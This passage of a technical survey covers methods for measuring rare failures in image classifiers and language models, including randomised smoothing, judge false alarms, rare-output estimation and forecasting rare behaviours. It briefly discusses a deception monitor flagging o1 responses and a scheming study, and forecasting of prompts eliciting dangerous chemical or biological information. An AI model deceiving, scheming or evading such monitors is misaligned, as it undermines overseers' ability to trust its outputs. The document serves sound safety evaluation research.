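A comfortable margin widens the difference between noise and attacks. Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which inputs lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows. Random noise then still causes failures at a steady rate, but the classifier is too sensitive to be useful. Noise cannot expose the weaknesses of the networks that look good in ordinary tests.

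They also trained networks on images with added noise. Even large noise did not make the networks much less susceptible to attacks, and it reduced their accuracy considerably. The smaller noise in *PRBench* reduced accuracy by only about a point but gave no protection from AutoAttack either.

### The case for tolerating rare failures

Robey and colleagues argue that rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training, and that a network should be allowed to fail on them as long as its failure rate around each input stays within a tolerance η.

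The main theoretical example has two classes of points, each following a bell curve in d dimensions, and perturbations drawn uniformly from an L2 ball. A classifier that must withstand every perturbation in the ball makes more errors than the best possible classifier, and the difference does not vanish as d grows. If the classifier may fail on a fixed positive share of perturbations, however small, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so tolerating rare failures removes nearly all of the extra error when d is large.

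They also prove that some learning problems need many more training examples for worst-case robustness than for robustness with a tolerance. The proof constructs these problems for the purpose, so it doesn't show that image classification is one of them.

The training method uses conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes:

1. Draw several random perturbations of each training image and compute the loss for each.
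2. Find the threshold that separates the worst share η of the losses from the rest.
3. Update the network to reduce the losses above the threshold.

The table gives their results on all test images, with an L∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The third column is the share of images with a measured failure rate of at most 1%.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy without noise | Within 1% tolerance | Accuracy under PGD attack |
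|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, their method | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| MNIST, their method | 99.3% | 98.5% | 26.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the method gives the best result for a user who faces only noise, but attacks on it almost always succeed. On MNIST, it is a poor choice for nearly everyone because it brings another 0.2% of images within tolerance but loses 68 points of accuracy under attack.

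*PRBench* includes a rerun of this method that produced quite a different network. Its accuracy without noise was 89.9%, and about 83% of all images were within the 1% tolerance. It kept 33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, so PGD alone would have greatly overstated its security. The rerun may have used different settings, so the method's low ranking in the benchmark may not apply to the version that Robey and colleagues trained.

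### The security case against it

A low failure rate gives little protection against an attacker for the same reason that it is easy to achieve. For a linear classifier in the two-class example, withstanding all but a share η of the perturbations in a ball of radius r is equivalent to withstanding every perturbation up to a smaller radius. With 3,072 inputs, that smaller radius is about 0.04r when η is 1% and only 0.11r when η is one in a billion. Cutting η by a factor of ten million therefore increases the length of the perturbation an attacker needs by less than a factor of three.

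Rates also matter less to an attacker because failures can be reused. If a spammer finds one altered image that gets past a filter, they can send it a million times and every copy will get through, however rarely random images do. In the models that Sutton and colleagues analyse, a perturbation that works on one input also works, with high probability, on other inputs from the same class. They describe a network that resists noise but fails under small attacks as dangerous for any critical application, because its test results look excellent.

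A low failure rate can still be enough when no attacker controls the input. A camera inside a locked machine, for example, faces dust, vibration and sensor noise, and its owner can reasonably accept one error in a million. But if strangers can submit images and gain something from an error, the tester should report the results of strong attacks or a proof of robustness, and treat p only as a measure of reliability.

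### Probabilistic adversarial training

Adversarial training protects against attackers but loses accuracy, and noise training has the opposite weakness. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, look for something in between by training on less extreme adversarial examples. They treat an adversarial example as a random draw from a density proportional to

exp( c₂ · loss(x′) − c₁ · ‖x′ − x‖₂² ),

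where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Likely draws are close to the original image x and have a high loss. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two.

1. For each training image, start from a random image, then repeatedly add Gaussian noise and take a step towards higher density.
2. Give each resulting example a weight proportional to exp(−β · loss), so that the most extreme examples count for less.
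3. Update the network to reduce the weighted loss.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 80.6% of the new network's correct predictions stayed correct under noise at a scale of 0.2, compared with 77.0% after PGD training. At a scale of 0.1, the figures were nearly equal, at 95.5% and 95.3%. These percentages must leave out misclassified images, because the new network's accuracy without noise is only 82.4%. Multiplying by each network's accuracy to include all images gives 66.5% and 63.2% at a scale of 0.2, so the improvement remains.

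Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. That decrease is more than a quarter of the protection that PGD training had provided, though Zhang and colleagues call it nominal.

The theory behind the method is less specific than it looks. The paper proves a lower bound on probabilistic robustness in terms of the divergence between two distributions. Most of the terms cancel when written out, which leaves

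p ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any failing input).

Markov's inequality also bounds the failure rate p using the average loss under noise. When the network fails on an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss is 0.01, p is at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%.

The bound therefore improves whenever the average loss under random noise falls, and training on noisy images is already designed to lower that loss. According to the paper's convergence theorem, the ideal version of the weighting gives the same gradient as noise training. The practical version uses much weaker weights. With the suggested β of 0.001, an example with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an example with no loss. In practice, the method is probably closer to ordinary adversarial training with a gentler attack.

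The main comparison covers seven other ways of training a robust network but omits training on random noise, the obvious alternative. It is also unclear how much the weights help. Removing them lowered survival at the largest noise scale by 0.8 points for the CIFAR-10 network and by 3.1 points for a larger CIFAR-100 network, but made no difference for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The results table doesn't include an estimate of variation between random seeds, which can be large, as Le and Cao found for certified robustness.

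### Randomised smoothing

Random sampling can give a worst-case guarantee if the user changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier from an existing network. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

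Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the top label. If p_A is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within L2 distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99% the radius is 0.58.

The proof asks how much harm an attacker can do by moving the input, and with it the whole cloud of noisy copies.

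1. The attacker shifts the centre of the cloud by a vector of length L. Before the shift, the network gave the top label to at least a share p_A of the cloud.
2. Among all networks consistent with that share, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Every step then moves the cloud straight into the failure region.
3. For that network, the top label's share after the shift is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ ).
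4. The share stays above 1/2 as long as L is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example with σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.25 lowers the top label's share from 99% to 91% at worst. A shift of 0.58 can lower it to 50%.

The two-input example network comes close to this worst case. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, it fails on 4.4% of draws around (0, 0), so p_A is 95.6% and R is about 1.48. The original network's nearest failure is also about 1.48 away in the L2 norm. The two values are close because the sloped part of the network's boundary is straight and accounts for nearly all of the failures.

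In general, though, the guarantee does not apply to the original network. Suppose the network fails in a tiny pocket right next to an image, and the noise lands in that pocket with probability one in a million. An attacker can use the pocket against the original network, but the smoothed classifier loses only one vote in a million, and its radius would be 4.75σ if p_A were known exactly. Smoothing also tolerates frequent failures. A network that fails on 10% of noisy copies still gives a radius of 1.28σ after smoothing, while an unsmoothed network has no guaranteed radius even if its violation probability is 10⁻⁹.

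Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and choose the most common label.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how often the network returns that label.
3. Compute an exact binomial lower bound on its probability, with error probability α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

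The draws in step 2 must be new because the label was chosen to suit the first set. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 98.9%. With σ = 0.25, using this bound instead of the observed 99% reduces the radius only from 0.58 to 0.57. The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most 0.1% per image.

### The limits of the smoothed guarantee

The number of draws, n, limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), as in the zero-failure formula, so the largest possible radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, that is about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 10⁵ draws, but the formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ takes about 24 million.

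A larger σ raises the limit on the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify, even for networks trained on noisy images, as the paper's were. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, it was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of images. The paper also lists 19% at radius 2 for σ = 0.5, but the limit for that σ is 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

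These radii are small if an attacker can change every pixel. An L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of 127 brightness steps in one value of one pixel. But an ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and if all of them change equally, each can change by only a third of a step. The certificate therefore provides very little protection in the L∞ norm.

Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. That is true if the aim is to find the original network's failures with noise no larger than a few times the attack. Smoothing avoids the problem by using much larger noise, but the network must then recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet image has an L2 length of about 97, at least a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify. With noise of that size, about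 one draw in 14,000 crosses a flat boundary 3.8σ away, whatever the dimension.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, using an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Ordinary predictions need fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no label had a clear enough lead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

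An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Within the certified radius, a perturbation can't change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but it can push the top label's share down to just over half, and the sampled version will then abstain most of the time. For a system that must always answer, such as one that steers a vehicle, abstaining could be as harmful as a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a lead large enough for the sampled classifier to detect.

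## Applying probability estimates to generative models

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token and repeats. It either picks the most probable token each time or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Image generators usually start from random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

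For a fixed prompt, the violation probability p is the chance that a random output fails, even if nothing perturbs the prompt. For a population of prompts, p is the chance of failure when both the prompt and the output are drawn at random. The tester can still estimate this by counting failures, as with images, if each trial uses a newly drawn prompt and one output.

Text inputs are harder to handle than images because the smallest change to a sentence replaces a whole character, whereas a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Replacing a character may make no difference or reverse the meaning, so testers have no agreed radius within which the answer should stay the same.

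Failures are also harder to recognise. A classifier fails when its label is wrong, but an essay has no single correct version. A person or another program has to judge each output, and the judge can make mistakes.

### False alarms and small failure rates

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of outputs. An automatic judge catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1% of the good outputs. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 outputs.

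| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of outputs, eleven times the true failure rate, and 92% of the flags are false. Drawing more outputs doesn't correct the error, because the estimate converges to 1.09%. The zero-failure test becomes useless, since even a model that never fails would get about 46 flags in 4,603 draws.

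If the tester knows the judge's error rates, some algebra removes the bias:

p = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%.

But the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1.1% and the tester assumes 1%, the formula gives 0.21%. If the true rate is 0.9%, the formula gives a negative number. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 950,000 outputs already known to be good.

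Missed failures distort the estimate less than false alarms do. A judge that misses 10% of failures lowers the estimate by a tenth, however rare the failures are. A tester looking for rare failures should therefore prefer a judge with few false alarms, and have people check every flagged output. In the example, reviewers would read 1,089 flagged outputs and confirm 90 failures, but the tester would still know little about the failures the judge missed. If reviewers also read 1,000 unflagged outputs and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged outputs would be 0.3%, three times the model's true failure rate.

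*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card for o1, which reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. A monitor that wrongly flags one honest response in 600 would give the same figure for a model that never deceives, so the figure means little without the monitor's false-alarm rate.

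### Small changes to a prompt

The test most similar to the image tests is to perturb a sentence and see whether the model's answer changes. Levy and colleagues did this with RoMA, which fits a normal distribution to the runner-up label's score. They tested two training checkpoints of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model tuned to label sentences as positive or negative. Because the output is still a label, the test doesn't need a judge to decide whether the answer changed.

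The test used up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences, made by replacing random words with words of similar meaning. Similarity was measured with Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, and had to be at least 0.65. The scores followed a normal curve for 82% of sentences on the better checkpoint and 75% on the final one. Robustness averaged 97.2% and 96.6%, respectively. The better checkpoint was more robust on negative sentences, and the final checkpoint was more robust on positive ones.

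The similarity threshold replaces a radius, but it does not reliably select words with similar meanings. Word2Vec learns from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "good" and "bad" can count as similar. A model may be right to change its label after such a swap, but the method counts the change as a failure.

In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measure the robustness of text-to-image models, whose outputs have no labels. They define robustness as the probability that a random small change to the prompt leaves the distribution of images unchanged. They measure similarity with CLIP, a model that can compare texts and images with each other.

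1. Make random typing errors in about 10% of the prompt's words by inserting, deleting, substituting or swapping characters, or by hitting a neighbouring key.
2. Discard the new prompt if CLIP finds it too different from the original. This is meant to exclude changes such as "a red ball" to "a red bell".
3. Generate images from the new prompt and use CLIP to score how well each one matches the original prompt.
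4. Compare these scores with those of images from the original prompt, and count a failure if they are significantly lower.
5. After each perturbation, update a lower bound on robustness, using the same margin of error as PRoA, and stop when the bound reaches the target.

Generating images is slow, so step 4 has up to five stages and ends early if the answer is clear. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 perturbations were harmless, and step 4 needed only the first stage for 246 of those.

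Zhang and colleagues report that 70 to 100 perturbations were enough to verify a robustness of 80% for one prompt. But with 100 perturbations and no failures, the paper's formula gives a lower bound below 80% at every confidence level, and 95% confidence requires at least 146 perturbations. The conclusion may still be right, because if the number of perturbations were fixed in advance at 100, an exact binomial test could verify 80% robustness at 95% confidence with up to 13 failures.

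The test in step 4 can also make errors. If it wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, a perfectly robust model will score about 95%. This hardly matters for a target of 80%, but it makes a target of 99% unreachable. The test can miss changes too, because an image can look quite different and still match the original prompt equally well.

ProTIP is more useful for comparisons, where such errors partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues compared three programs that correct a prompt's spelling before it reaches the model. Autocorrect improved robustness the most on the 36 prompts they tested.

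### The probability of one rare token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model's next token is a particular rare one. The prompts come from a known distribution in which each token is independent of the others. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, so its output is not random, and the task has no judge error.

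The experiments used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, including Python code, Spanish text and strings of hexadecimal characters. The reference probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. These values are rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many prompts. The targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling would rarely produce any given target token in that many runs.

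Two of the methods use importance sampling. Suppose the target appears only when two particular tokens are both in the prompt, and each token occurs independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true probability of the target is then 10⁻⁶. If the tester raises each token's probability to 1/2, a quarter of the prompts trigger the target. Each of these prompts gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, and multiplying that weight by 1/4 gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁶.

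The difficulty is finding the tokens to favour:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's score on average. It makes helpful tokens more likely but still draws every position independently, so it can't favour combinations, such as prompts whose last two tokens are the same.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** favours whole prompts that give the target a high score. It walks from prompt to prompt, replacing one token at a time and using gradients to suggest the replacement.

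Both methods need to find prompts that produce the target, and they estimate a probability of zero if they find none. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried two methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its answer.

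Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the final activations for random prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Suppose the target output requires an unusual value in both parts, each with probability 1 in 10,000. The real samples would contain about six or seven of each but almost certainly none with both. About 43 of the synthetic samples would have both, which gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁸. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

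The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, performed better than QLD. QLD performed better than the normal curve, which was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

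Wu and Hilton's ranking depends on a correction that an ordinary tester could not make, because it requires the true probabilities. Their loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate.

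Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and where the tails of that distribution were wrong, especially for hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low.

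I'd use QLD for a safety test and the splitting method for an accurate estimate, but we can't infer much about modern chatbots from either result. The largest model has four layers, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a judge to define more realistic failures, for example by asking GPT-4 whether a program contains bugs. This defines the event precisely, but the estimate is then the probability that GPT-4 answers yes, including false alarms.

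### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the results at the larger scale. For each test prompt they measure p, the chance that a random output shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then extrapolate from the highest values:

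1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln P(ψ > t) = a·t + b, by least squares.
3. Set the left side to ln(1/n) and solve for t. The answer, −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the highest score among n prompts.

The paper's formula has the wrong sign for b; the version above corrects it. The line comes from extreme value theory, which CLEVER also uses, and from the assumption that the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three possible limits.

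Under this forecast, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. If the highest p is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast for the highest p is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%, so a modest change in one measurement lowers the forecast almost sixfold.

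Most tests used prompts that ask Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The alternative, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
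| Share of prompts with p above a threshold, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Extrapolating from the tail is clearly better than fitting all the data, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, so it usually errs on the cautious side.

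The third row matters because a developer can have a serious problem without any especially risky prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

Most of these values of p are the probability of one exact sentence, calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Other sentences with the same meaning don't count, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in forecasting the highest p was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Their predictions of whether the highest p would exceed 0.5 were right 75% of the time.

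Repeated sampling creates its own bias, because the highest estimates are high partly by chance. If 1,000 prompts all have a true p of 1% and the tester draws 100 outputs from each, the highest estimate will usually be 5% or 6%. Re-estimating p from fresh outputs for the ten selected prompts would correct this.

The extrapolation fails when the test prompts don't reach the part of the distribution that matters. With 100 test prompts, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which is not very extreme. The problem is worse when there is a sudden change. For example, if one prompt in 50,000 contains a trigger that always causes the failure, a set of 1,000 test prompts will miss it 98% of the time, and the ten highest scores may show no sign of it.

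The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so new kinds of prompt invalidate it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They provide no uncertainty estimates, and they checked the forecasts only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, which is far fewer prompts than the billions that a popular model receives.

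### Failure rates with confidence intervals

Two papers from 2026 give intervals. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling on templates of school maths problems that current models almost always solve. On one template, with an evaluation size of one million, gpt-oss-20b at its low setting failed 0.0254% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.0328% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.0614%. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%, so even the best of the three fails about 25 times as often as that standard allows. When a model had no failures on a template, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.00053%, the exact binomial bound for a million draws at an error probability of 0.5%.

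A million draws are feasible for short maths problems but not for long outputs or slow judges. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rates down to about 10⁻⁵ from only 1,024 judged outputs. They study failures that a developer has already made rare by fine-tuning, meaning further training on good examples, and use the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning:

1. For every possible next token, let d be its log-probability in the earlier model minus its log-probability in the fine-tuned one. Add α·d to the earlier model's log-probability and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the earlier one, while larger values usually bring the failures back.
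2. Generate unjudged outputs at several values of α and measure how far their distribution has moved. Use this to choose an α at which failures should be common but not yet close to 100%.
3. Draw 1,024 outputs at that α and have the judge count the failures.
4. For each failing output, compute how fast its log-probability changes with α. The average estimates the slope of the log failure rate.
5. Follow that slope in a straight line back to α = 0 and α = −1.

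A parser and executable tests check the outputs, which should produce far fewer false alarms than using another language model. In one test, Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret codes without the time taken revealing anything about them. At α = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed (12%). The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so a small error in the slope would greatly change its estimated failure rate. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a slope 10% steeper would cut it by more than half.

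Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Importance sampling on the same outputs was slightly more accurate in typical cases but sometimes failed badly. In one programming task, its estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, because the amplified model never wrote the programs that made the fine-tuned model fail. The straight-line estimate was 1.31 times the true rate.

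The intervals are less reliable than the estimates. For the 12 targets that involve whole functions, Reichherzer and colleagues give a 95% interval for the ratio of the estimate to the direct count. If the method were correct, nearly all of these intervals should contain 1, but only seven of the 12 do. One estimate was about an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high, and both intervals exclude 1 by a wide margin. The intervals account for random sampling error but not for the possibility that the true curve bends between the amplified model and the real one.

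The method also requires every token probability from both models, so an outsider can't apply it to a closed model. A tester without that access has to run the model many times and count the failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent and the judge missed no cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 0.11%.
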